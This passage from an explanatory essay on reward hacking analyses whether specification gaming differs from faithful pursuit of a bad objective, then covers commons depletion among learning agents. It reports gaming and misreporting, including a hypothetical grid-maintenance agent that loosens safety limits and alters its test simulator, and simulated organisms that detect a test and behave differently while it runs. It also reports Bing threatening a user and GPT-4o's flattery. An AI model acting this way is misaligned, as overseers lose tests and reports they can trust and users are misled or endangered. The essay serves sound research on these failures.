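Here I is the information in bits. D measures the distance between the threshold and the primordial value, and it increases as safe outcomes become rarer. Formally, D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated objective. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages.

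The 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach. Suppose the designer names one safe outcome and the agent can't reach it. The agent then moves on to the proxy's next-ranked outcome, which must also be safe. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, it may go through about a million outcomes before it finds that one, and the proxy needs to be right about nearly all of them.

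Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading gets too high. The agent loosens the limits on these readings, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

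They present both steps as reward hacking. Altering the simulator is clearly gaming, because the tests no longer test anything, but loosening the limits is closer to faithful pursuit, since it does prevent outages for a while. The theorem does not depend on this difference, because it requires only that the agent find the outcome the proxy ranks highest. A designer who forbids altering the simulator removes only one bad outcome from a list too long to check.

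Whether the information requirement is prohibitive depends heavily on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for V̄ + σ̄/2 and a p of one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily provide. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and that the designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick out a safe one. Their conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or particular outcomes are extraordinarily hard to attain. Both may well be true in the real world, and the bound is only a minimum,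 but the theorem does not establish either condition.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This is clearly false of human preferences, since a world with one more fish in the lake is about as good as a world without it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and everything in a group has the same reward. The agent can then generalize perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that this hardly helps if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable, because the agent still has to go through as many groups as it previously did outcomes. This will not convince someone who thinks that values generalize broadly, from one kind of situation to another.

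The result also applies only when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and the agent actually maximizes that proxy. Developers usually stop training a model before releasing it, and its parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues concede that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective once it is in use. It might still behave as though it were, and they leave open when that would be dangerous. This concession is slightly at odds with their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial development.

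The argument also has little bearing on designers who intend the harm they cause. In the model, an outcome is catastrophic only if it is bad by the designer's own standards. If the proxy matches the designer's wishes perfectly, the agent serves the designer well, even if it harms other people.

Marklund and colleagues call their theorem about the value of limited capability Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies are better than others, then some combination of proxy and capability limit does better than V₀, however little information the designer can convey. The limit is a KL penalty that keeps the agent's choices close to those uninformed policies. The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

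A similar penalty kept Ziegler and colleagues' model close to its pretrained version. After the sign error, this made the output more offensive, because the model produced fluent obscenity instead of gibberish. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes an initial policy with no knowledge, and a pretrained language model can already write. Keeping a model close to its starting point is a safeguard only if the starting point can't do much harm with the objective it receives.

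Limits on capability also limit what a system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest a second remedy, to keep updating the objective while the agent works. The designer could correct the agent as problems appear, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. How well this works depends on the feedback. The GPT-4o update was partly meant to make better use of user feedback, but OpenAI thinks this feedback probably made the flattery worse.

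## Whether a firm line separates gaming from faithful pursuit

GPT-4o's flattery and the boat in the lagoon can each pass for gaming or for faithful pursuit. If so many cases can go either way, perhaps the distinction isn't real. The argument for giving it up is short:

1. A system that games its objective maximizes the objective that people specified.
2. A system that faithfully pursues a bad objective also maximizes the objective that people specified.
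3. In both cases, the error lies in the specification.
4. So gaming and faithful pursuit are the same failure.

Several researchers' writings support this view. In a 2018 comment on Krakovna's list of examples, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called such failures "errors in specifying the objective, period". Manheim (2019) quotes the remark in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Manheim doubts that the failures are avoidable, though the remark might seem to imply it, because AI systems are becoming more complex and increasingly interact.

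Researchers' use of the terms also blurs the distinction. Shah and colleagues treat every mismatch between what designers want and what they specify as specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues write that gaming often "reflects the agent optimizing the objective exactly as specified", which could also define faithful pursuit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe models that exploit flaws in a task specification, but their working definition requires only a high score that nobody intended. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Another is "proxy optimization", which means optimizing a poorly correlated proxy, and the CoastRunners boat could count as either specification gaming or proxy optimization.

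In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego brick at one end and AlphaGo's move 37 at the other, and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. This is weaker evidence against a firm line between gaming and faithful pursuit than it looks, because their spectrum runs from undesirable surprises to desirable ones, according to how correct the specification is. An agent that empties a lake because its owner asked for the largest possible catch surprises nobody, so it has no obvious place there. Even without an exact dividing point, the two ends could still differ in ways that matter, as wading and swimming do.

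### What the premises establish

Gaming systems often don't maximize their objectives. The arm that flipped the Lego brick collected only the reward for an intermediate stage. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an early copy of Krakovna's list, describes an agent in the game Elevator Action that stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. The premise therefore has to be the weaker one that a gaming system scores well on its objective, or at least better than before. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since faithful systems also score well on their objectives.

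A more serious problem is that "the specified objective" can mean either the reward formula or what the person who wrote it took it to mean. The same list includes a hobbyist's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors, hoping it would learn to avoid obstacles. It learned to drive backwards instead, because it had no bumpers on the back. The robot did well by the formula but badly by what the owner took the formula to mean, which was to move fast without bumping into things.

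The agent that empties the lake brings in the largest catch both by the formula and by the owner's understanding of it. The argument works only if "objective" means the formula throughout, and that reading leaves out the owner's understanding, which separates the cases.

A defender could reply that the machine has only the formula to work from. Dharna and colleagues similarly write that optimization does not distinguish between a brilliant insight and a clever loophole. This seems right for the Roomba, so any line has to depend on what people understood. It is less clear for language models, since METR's tests suggested that these models can often identify what users want.

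The claim that the error lies in the specification is true partly because "specification" is broad enough to include the training environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that simulated the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting and extinguished fireballs as they formed. The error was in how the network simulated fireballs, not in the goal of scoring well at Doom.

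When a lake owner's lease is about to expire, asking for the largest catch is an error by the village's standards but not by the owner's. The hospital algorithm had a different fault, because it predicted cost when its stated purpose was to find need. All three cases can be called errors, but they have little else in common.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. One doctor might prescribe the wrong drug, while another prescribes the right drug but writes so illegibly that the pharmacist dispenses the wrong one. Both have made an error in a prescription, but a hospital that treated these as the same failure might give handwriting lessons to the first doctor, who needs to learn pharmacology.

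Formal definitions don't provide a firm line either. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with distinguishing reward hacking from ordinary misspecification. In one sense they do, because a proxy can be wrong and still unhackable, like the request to clean only the attic and the bedroom. But their distinction is between misspecification that can do harm and misspecification that can't, so it doesn't show whether a system used a loophole.

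### Four candidate criteria

If the line depends on what the designers understood, it should be possible to write down a test for it. On four plausible versions, harmful behaviour counts as gaming if:

- the proxy tracked the goal before optimization began
- the system took a route that the designers had not considered
- the designers, on seeing the behaviour, would repair the measure and keep their aim
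- closing one loophole would restore the intended behaviour

The Roomba seems to meet all four criteria. While it drove forwards, bumper hits were a good measure of collisions. Its owner presumably hadn't thought of it driving in reverse, would still want a robot that avoids furniture, and could probably fix the problem with a rear bumper. Other cases meet some of the criteria but not others.

### A proxy that once worked

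Requiring that the proxy once tracked the goal rules out accidents such as the flipped sign, where the reward was backwards from the start. The requirement also fits a common account of how proxies fail. Manheim lists four ways, taken from earlier work with Garrabrant, and all of them can begin with a proxy that tracked the goal. The measure may contain noise. The designers' model may leave out factors that dominate under enough optimization. Optimization may create conditions under which the relationship between proxy and goal changes. The agent's actions may also break the causal link that made the measure useful, as when the Roomba turned round and its collisions stopped pressing the bumper.

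This criterion is too broad because random error alone can satisfy it. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus an independent random error, and the goal and the error follow bell curves with the same spread. An option that scores 10 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal, because random error accounts for the other 5. This gap grows with stronger selection on the proxy. The proxy therefore tracked the goal and diverged from it under optimization, even though nobody exploited anything.

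The hospital algorithm also meets the criterion, since sicker patients tend to cost more. The criterion may also exclude clear cases of gaming. For example, an untrained arm moving at random probably tips a Lego brick over more often than it lifts it. If so, the height of the brick's bottom face was never a good proxy for stacking.

### An unexpected route

Designers usually close the loopholes they think of, so those that survive are usually ones nobody considered. But welcome solutions can be just as unexpected. AlphaGo researcher David Silver recalls that Go players were so shocked by the program's move 37 that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Human players have since improved by learning from such moves.

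Move 37 is easy to exclude because winning was the aim. The controller of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils, is harder to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed physicists who had doubted that it could. It used coils meant for a different purpose, and this put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers then successfully retrained the controller without those coils.

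The system's objective was to keep the plasma stable, and it did so by a route nobody had considered. It is hard to find a loophole in that objective, because the plasma really was stable. The missing constraint was so obvious to a physicist that none of the designers wrote it down, which makes the case resemble the robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

The criterion also fails when designers know about a loophole in advance. Beigi and colleagues deliberately put weaknesses in their coding tests, and a model that exploited those weaknesses was still gaming the tests.

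It helps somewhat to ask instead whether people who knew exactly what they had specified would have been surprised by how the system did well on it. Anyone who knew that the sign was wrong would have expected offensive text. Anyone who knew that the label was cost would have expected predictions of cost, though a consequence of making those predictions was hidden in the hospital case. The Roomba's owner, however, could see where the bumpers were and was presumably still surprised.

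This criterion comes closer than the others to separating a loophole from a plain reading. But it still gives the wrong answer for planted loopholes, and under it, whether a behavior counts as gaming depends on what the designers have seen before. A second team that put CoastRunners in a racing benchmark would expect the boat to circle, so the same behavior would no longer count as gaming.

### Repairing the measure or changing the aim

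Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen, so that it would explore. The agent left the starting room, then stopped at a spot in the first town where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden kept the aim of exploration but changed how it was measured by raising the threshold for novelty, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

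The remedy is different when an owner asks for the largest catch and then regrets the empty lake. The agent counted the fish correctly, so the owner has to change what they want.

This criterion looks promising, but it also misclassifies the hospital algorithm. It counts the algorithm's behaviour as gaming because the new label left the aim unchanged, yet the algorithm used no trick. The criterion does seem to draw a real line between a wrong measure and a wrong aim, but faithful optimization of a harmful objective can involve either.

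The answer also depends on whom one asks. Batra and colleagues (2024) wanted to collect as many ways for a simulated humanoid to walk as possible, sorted by how long each foot touched the ground. They removed a rule that normally ends the trial when the robot's body drops too low. They had assumed that a value of zero was unreachable, since a walker's feet must touch the ground at some point. The robot reached zero by falling over at once and gliding along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. Someone who needs a walking robot would consider this an exploit to be fixed, but Batra and colleagues considered it a finding because they had removed the rule to see what would turn up.

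People can also change their minds about a solution. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for arrangements of optical equipment that would entangle photons in complex ways. Krenn gave it two crystals as photon sources and assumed that the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. After a week, the program found a solution with ten. Krenn could reasonably have suspected a fault in the simulator. After several days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, who supervised the research, he realized that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that makes it impossible to tell which crystal the photons came from. The idea led to a paper and several later discoveries.

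The program's solution was the same before and after those discussions. If Krenn had insisted that each crystal supply one pair of photons, the same solution would have violated the rules, and correcting the violation would have eliminated the discovery.

### One loophole at a time

The Pokémon agent needed only one change, and so did ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each requires. The writer began adding comments describing its simple scripts as needing advanced skills, and the labeller assigned labels to match. Pourcel and colleagues, who built the system, stopped this by showing the labeller only the code, without the comments.

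In other cases a repair leads to a new exploit. The designers of a StarCraft II benchmark rewarded agents for damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, so the agents let these enemies recover and then attacked them again, in a cycle. After the designers had patched this, according to Dharna and colleagues, agents turned to running out of bounds so that the game's own AI would fight for them. (Jakob Foerster, who contributed the second story, places it in the first experiments without extra rewards, so the order is uncertain.)

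Simulated organisms did something similar in an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2001). A researcher wanted to keep the organisms from replicating faster, so the program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating while it lasted. This is a clear case of gaming, and it continued after the researcher randomized the test's inputs. The organisms then evolved to do the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, which let them sometimes pass the test by chance.

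A single correction can also fix a failure that involved no loophole. Restoring the right sign would presumably have fixed Ziegler and colleagues' language model, and a new label removed most of the excess in the hospital case. It also isn't always obvious what counts as one loophole. Whidden's agent could watch flowers because its reward favoured novelty, because the game had random animations, and because it saw raw pixels instead of objects. Dharna and colleagues point out that changing what the agent sees might only move the problem, since the agent could look for novelty at the new level of description.

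One also learns the answer only after trying a repair, which is too late for somebody who is deciding what to repair.

### Sorting catalogued cases

No single criterion firmly separates gaming from faithful pursuit. Some cases are still easy to classify, but others fit neither category. The table classifies twelve cases, each involving a single system or program.

| Case | What happened | Placement | Reason |
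|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | A debugging algorithm made a sorting program output an empty list | Gaming | The test checked only that the output was in order, and assumed that the items would still be there |
| Pokémon flowers | The agent watched animations to collect novelty reward | Gaming | New pixels stood in for new places, and one change restored exploration |
| NetHack camping | Agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points | Faithful pursuit of a poor proxy, though arguable | The score openly rewards killing monsters, and the agents used no glitch |
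| Wedding parties | A model trained for positive sentiment turned every story into a wedding | Disputed | It depends on whether weddings are the most positive topic or only the one the scorer was surest about |
| Tokamak coils | The controller stabilized plasma but strained the machine | Faithful pursuit with a harmful side effect | The plasma was stable, and nobody had written down a limit on strain |
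| Running gaits | A simulated body hopped and dived instead of running normally | Faithful pursuit, or no failure | The reward was distance, and the case is a failure only if somebody wanted a human style |
| Move 37 | AlphaGo made a move that broke with convention | No failure | It helped to win, which was the aim |
| Galactica's invented papers | A science model made up references, some with real authors | Probably a failure of capability | False references served neither the users nor any known loophole |
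| Eurisko's fleets | A program won a war-game contest with huge numbers of stationary, defenceless ships | **No category** | It was a success for the entrant and a loophole for anyone defending the spirit of the game |
| Montezuma's key | An agent made a key reappear in a video game | **No category** | It may be a bug or an intended feature |
| Polyworld's "indolent cannibals" | Simulated creatures stayed put, mated and ate their children | **No category** | Nobody had set the creatures a task |
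| Bing's threats | A chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them | **No category** | The objective given for it explains almost any output |

The placements are only as reliable as the descriptions they are based on. The descriptions of program repair, the running gaits, Galactica, Eurisko, Montezuma's key, Polyworld and Bing come from two copies of Krakovna's list, which are brief and don't always agree. For a 2018 evolution game, *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes creatures that eat their own children, while *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the game's programmer on removing a strategy that let creatures "gain energy by suffocating themselves". The description of creatures eating their children seems to be the Polyworld text, put in the wrong entry.

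The earlier copy mostly describes what each system did, while the later one adds an intended goal and a misspecified goal, so someone other than the designers may have supplied the intentions. This matters for the running gaits, where the later copy gives the intended goal as human-like running, but the earlier copy mentions only that the model learned unusual gaits to increase its reward. *Specification gaming examples in AI* restricts the list to clear hacks, and hopping isn't a clear hack if the aim was just to cover ground.

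Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, won its contest two years in a row. The later copy lists its intended goal as winning within the "spirit of the game". That sounds more like what the organizers wanted than what someone who entered a program to win would want. With Montezuma's key, the relevant intention is that of another group, the people who made the game decades before anyone trained an agent on it. A definition that refers to "the designers" doesn't specify whose intentions count.

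The creatures in Polyworld, an artificial-life simulation, needed energy to survive, but giving birth used none. This is an obvious flaw in how the simulation accounted for energy, so one could classify the case as an exploited environment. But the only objective was survival, which applied because creatures that failed at it died out. The result was a failure if the simulation was meant to produce plausible biology, but not if it was meant to show what would evolve.

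Bing and Galactica raise a different difficulty. The later copy lists Bing's misspecified goal as outputting the most likely next word. If a threat was the most likely way to continue a hostile conversation, the chatbot pursued that goal faithfully. But the same is true of nearly everything a language model writes, including polite and accurate answers, so this goal doesn't explain why Bing made threats. Galactica's misspecified goal is listed as helping scientists write papers, but inventing references fails at that goal as well as the intended one.

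Galactica's behaviour may not have been a failure of capability, since the references presumably looked right. A commenter on the essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* noted that this classification depends on what "competent" means, and that it can't simply mean earning high reward or doing what people want. Another commenter suggested that behaviour is competent if it scores well under some imaginable, reasonable reward function. By that standard, Galactica was competent at producing plausible references and Bing at intimidating people, though nobody had asked for either.

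The wedding-party example could still be reclassified if somebody checked the facts. Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI accidentally trained the model to this extreme, suspected that the system scoring its stories measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. If so, the model exploited an error in the score. But it faithfully optimized a poorly chosen objective if readers really do find weddings happier than anything else.

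### Dropping the categories

Some writers respond to such difficulties by dividing the cases differently. "Outer vs inner misalignment" considers a system that is trained until it earns high reward and then tested in a new environment. It classes all competent, undesirable behaviour that earns high reward as outer misalignment, which includes both gaming and faithful pursuit of a bad objective. The only other misaligned class is goal misgeneralization, in which competent behaviour earns low reward. The essay treats reward tampering separately.

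The essay then replaces the classes with a question of degree: how much would the training rewards have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour? If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the rewards were at fault. If the system would have misbehaved under almost any rewards, the cause lies in how it generalizes. The answer can change as methods improve, because a failure that nobody can prevent through rewards today may be preventable that way later. The essay presents this as an advantage, since failures traceable to rewards are easier to fix.

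The essay considers a related question, how quickly a system's goals should respond to correction, and argues that a concept can define a useful spectrum without any particular boundary. This is a good reason not to dismiss a distinction because it isn't sharp. But the size of the fix doesn't separate gaming from faithful pursuit. A flipped sign takes one character to fix and isn't a loophole, while the StarCraft agents exploited loopholes that took repeated repairs.

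*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, written in 2023 for an introductory course on AI safety, argues for looking at root causes instead, because a single label hides failures with several causes. It proposes checking the learning algorithm, the reward function and the training environment separately. In the hide-and-seek game, for instance, the hiders found that they could push a ramp through the playground wall, which deprived the seekers of a tool they needed. The essay attributes this to broken physics as well as a bad reward, though people often mention only the reward.

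This method works well for hide-and-seek, and it should stop an engineer from looking only at the reward. It is less convincing for CoinRun, where the essay suggests that the reward, though "perfectly fine", could be improved by also favouring speed in reaching the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent that had only learned to go right would have received the speed bonus too. If anything that might be improved counts as a cause, an engineer will always find several causes, and fixing some of them will change nothing.

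The essay also applies the method to the agent that cut down its trees too fast and later learned restraint, and finds no clear root cause. The environment and the reward both seem fine, and the best suggestion is that the algorithm might learn faster. The essay acknowledges that an experienced engineer might find the advice obvious, and that nobody has the time and data to close every gap.

One reader objected that root causes are useless for finding solutions, because they don't divide AI safety into problems that people could solve separately. That seems too harsh when someone is debugging one agent and needs to know that the ramp goes through the wall. The objection is fairer if the method is meant as a plan for research.

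The three things to check also leave out the aim itself, which is a larger omission for telling gaming from faithful pursuit. An owner who really wants the largest catch before the lease expires has a working algorithm, a correct reward and a realistic lake, so a search for root causes would find nothing wrong.

Some people use a default for unclear cases instead of drawing a firm line. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes rules for a coding model's prompt. Under one rule, if the model can't decide whether an approach is legitimate or games the checks, it should assume gaming and choose the faithful approach. Under another, it should report tests that conflict with the specification and implement the specification anyway.

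In ordinary programming this default probably has little downside, because a legitimate solution usually exists. The downside would be greater in a search like Krenn's, where the best result broke a limit the programmer had taken for granted. The default also favours the specification whenever there is doubt, so it doesn't prevent harm that comes from following the specification faithfully.

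## Commons depletion as a collective-action failure

Following a specification faithfully can also do harm when no single specification is at fault. Each of the five boats on the lake serves its owner well, but the fish still disappear. Economists call this a social dilemma, because each participant has a reason to act selfishly although all would be better off if everyone held back.

Game theory explains why such a group can get stuck. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and understanding this doesn't help a participant who can't change what the others do.

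### Five extra tonnes

When the lake is full, at 100 tonnes of fish, the boats can take 50 tonnes in total every month, since the remaining fish double by the next. Taking less wouldn't bring more fish later, because the lake can't hold more than 100 tonnes.

Suppose first that one person owns the whole lake and takes 55 tonnes. The remaining 45 grow to only 90, so the next month the owner can take only 40 if the lake is to recover fully. The owner gains 5 tonnes now but loses 10 later, a net loss of 5.

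Suppose five boats take 10 tonnes each, and then one takes 15. The lake again grows back to only 90 tonnes, and the next month's catch again has to shrink by 10. The five boats share that cut equally, so the boat that took 5 extra loses only 2 and comes out 3 ahead. The other four lose 2 each. The group loses 5 overall, just as the lone owner did.

With n boats, taking x extra tonnes changes a boat's total catch by

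x − 2x/n

This is positive whenever n is greater than 2, so boats are tempted to take more once there are at least three of them. With two boats, the gain and the loss cancel out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) give the general rule that agents keep taking more as long as each one's share of the added loss is smaller than its own gain.

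The table shows one boat's catch over two months, in tonnes. Each boat takes either 10 or 15 in the first month. In the second, the boats share the most they can take while still letting the lake recover.

| Other boats that take 15 | This boat takes 10 | This boat takes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 |
| 1 | 18 | 21 |
| 2 | 16 | 19 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 |

Whatever the others do, a boat gets 3 tonnes more by taking 15. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for all five to take 15. They then can't fish in the second month, and each ends up with 15 tonnes instead of 20.

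Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a set of simulated social dilemmas, formally define a social dilemma, and the lake meets their definition. Everyone must do better when all hold back than when nobody does (20 tonnes against 15 for the lake). Someone who holds back must also do better when everyone else does too than when everyone else takes extra (20 against 12). Finally, there must be a temptation to take extra, from either greed or fear. The lake has both greed, meaning that taking extra yields more than holding back when most others hold back (23 against 20), and fear, meaning that it yields more when most others take extra (15 against 12).

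These calculations assume owners value next month's fish as much as this month's. If they discount the future at all, even with only two boats, the owners will be tempted to overfish, and a lone owner will overfish if next month's fish are worth less than half as much as this month's. The calculations also assume there will be a next month. In a final month, fish left in the lake are worth nothing to the owners, and even a lone owner would take all 100 tonnes.

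The outcome also depends on the boats cutting back once the stock has fallen. If they took 55 tonnes in one month and then went back to taking 50, the stock would fall to 90, 80, 60 and then 20, and the fifth month's harvest would empty the lake.

### How repeated play can support restraint

The table treats the first month's harvest as a single decision, but boats that meet every month can respond to what the others did. Suppose they each take 10 tonnes, on the understanding that if anyone takes more, all of them will fish out the lake the following month. A boat that takes 15 then gets a fifth of the remaining 90 tonnes and nothing after that, for a total of 33. By holding back it would have caught 40 tonnes after four months, and it could have kept fishing. (A boat big enough to take 60 tonnes at once would gain more by cheating, and restraint wouldn't overtake it until the seventh month.)

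The threat is believable because when the other boats are emptying the lake, any fish one boat leaves will go to them. Restraint can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game, although taking as much as possible is one too. But the owners have to see each other's catches and care enough about later months. A known final month also undermines the arrangement, since nobody can later punish cheating in that month, which weakens the threat in the month before, and so on back to the start.

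Game theory therefore doesn't predict that every commons will collapse. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) describes fishing at maximum effort as the equilibrium of a single round for agents that ignore the future. Perolat and colleagues note that human communities often organize themselves to protect a shared resource, usually by negotiating. They asked what would happen among agents that couldn't negotiate and could learn only by trial and error.

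### Twelve agents and a field of apples

Their experiment is the model for much of the later work on this problem. Agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are more likely to grow back if other apples are nearby. The chance at each step is 10 percent with more than four apples close by, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch therefore ends that patch until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can also tag each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Tagging has no direct effect on anyone's reward.

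Each agent learned independently with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action. The agent saw only the part of the map in front of it and received reward only for its own apples.

Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone before trying a group. This single-agent control keeps the environment and reward the same but uses only one agent, to test whether a failure requires a group. The control is useful because a lone agent can also destroy a resource, as Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent did. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the lone agent learned to harvest apples sustainably and came close to the best possible policy.

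The control is imperfect because the lone agent had a much smaller map than the group, so the comparison changes the map as well as the number of agents. A lone agent would have passed the test on the large map whatever it had learned, because Perolat and colleagues had designed that map so that a single agent could not strip it. On the small map failure was possible, since even an agent moving at random sometimes took every apple. The control therefore shows that the algorithm could learn restraint under this reward.

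The group of twelve agents went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents wandered about and picked the apples they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. This lasted for about the first 900 episodes. In the next phase, tragedy, the agents had become so good at finding and picking apples that the apples had no time to grow back. In one recorded episode, the apples ran out about halfway through. At the low point, around episode 1,500, the agents collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

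This pattern is quite different from reward exploitation. The CoastRunners boat earned a high score by circling its lagoon, and only the intended outcome suffered, whereas the apple agents' own rewards fell as they became more skilled. Someone watching only those rewards might have thought the agents were learning badly, even though each had become faster at the task it was rewarded for.

In the third phase, maturity, the harvest recovered to slightly more than its original level. The agents had learned to tag each other, first when apples were scarce and later when there were plenty, but not to leave apples for one another. Tagging kept some agents out of the game at all times, so fewer were picking and the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

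Another version of the experiment helps address the weakness in the single-agent control. On the large map, the researchers let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a territory, where it harvested sustainably and collected more than they did. The others generally stripped the rest of the map. All twelve had the same reward and the same map, but only the agent with nearly exclusive access to its apples conserved them.

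Recovery through conflict wasn't the best outcome available either. Late in training, an agent did better by tagging, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all of them to tag. But the group would have collected the most if seven of its members had not tagged.

Even this kind of recovery may depend on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the original results with DQN. But when they switched to PPO, which is more widely used in current research, the agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even after prolonged training. Caftory and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO learns only from the agents' current behavior, so once all of them are greedy, they gather no experience of anything else.

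### The same game with a shared reward

Besides running a single-agent control, one can keep the group and change what each agent is rewarded for, as Guo and colleagues did in their version of the apple game. The average return was 67 when each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, and 420 when all agents received the group's total as a common reward.

They also tried intermediate rewards, which counted other agents' apples at a fraction of the value of an agent's own. At a quarter, the return was only 70, but at a half it was 283. Something similar should happen in the lake. When a boat takes 5 extra tonnes, it gains 3 and the others lose 8, so it has no incentive to take them if its objective gives the others' fish more than three-eighths the weight of its own. The two games differ too much for the numbers to be comparable, but in both, giving a small weight to others' harvests may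 have no effect.

The apple game also turned out to contain fear but not greed. Guo and colleagues combined agents trained on the common reward with agents trained on individual rewards, and found that an agent did better by holding back if all the others held back. But a single selfish agent could severely reduce everyone else's harvest by taking the last apples in each patch. A group in which everyone holds back might therefore be stable, unlike the boats in the table, but agents that start out selfish have no safe way to reach that state.

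### One agent for each user

People increasingly use language models to act on their behalf, and these models can talk to each other, which the apple agents couldn't do. Communication might therefore solve the problem. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator agent that serves all users with teams in which each agent serves one user. They tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where users share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or the deadline for a software release.

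The computing scenarios come closest to a commons. In one, four users have 92 jobs that would need 288 million tokens of model output (a token is a word or part of one), but they share a budget of 100 million. The score is the value of the completed jobs relative to the best achievable value. Unlike the lake, the budget does not replenish once it is spent.

The teams got worse group results than the coordinator in all four environments, and they collapsed completely in two of them when they could not exchange messages. Messaging narrowed the gap, but much of it remained. The researchers say the size and direction of the gap depend on the model, the environment and any measures taken to help.

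Temptation doesn't explain all of this, because agents sometimes act without having read the relevant messages. In the scenarios about group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Another agent in the team almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working text in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When it didn't, the team was much less likely to honour it.

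The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read everything sent to it. With Claude Opus 5, the request survived in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with about 46 percent when they reran the cases without the check. Allowing only one designated agent to place the order made almost no difference. Some of the other behaviour looks more like conflict. In 72 percent of the Opus 5 team runs, at least one agent made a change that contradicted the user's request, such as removing an item the user had asked for, though the researchers don't establish that such changes caused the gap.

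The coordinator isn't strictly a single-agent control. The lone apple agent had the same reward as each member of the group, but the coordinator has a different objective from an agent that serves one user, because it handles everyone's requests. It also can't miss messages from other agents, because there are none. Its better results show that dividing the work between agents makes outcomes worse, but not how much of the difference comes from competing interests. *Worse Together* is therefore good evidence that groups of agents can fail together, but weaker evidence that they fail in the way the five boats do.

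### Are the rewards simply wrong?

The designers rewarded each apple agent only for its own apples. When Guo and colleagues replaced this reward with a shared one, the harvest grew sixfold. This result could be read as showing that commons depletion is just misspecification, with the same mistake copied into every agent.

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, give the best support for this view. For a designer who has a goal for a whole system and must choose a reward function for each of its parts, the tragedy of the commons is a result of badly chosen rewards. They contrast this designer, who can usually choose artificial agents' goals from scratch, with antitrust regulators, who have to add incentives to the goals companies already have.

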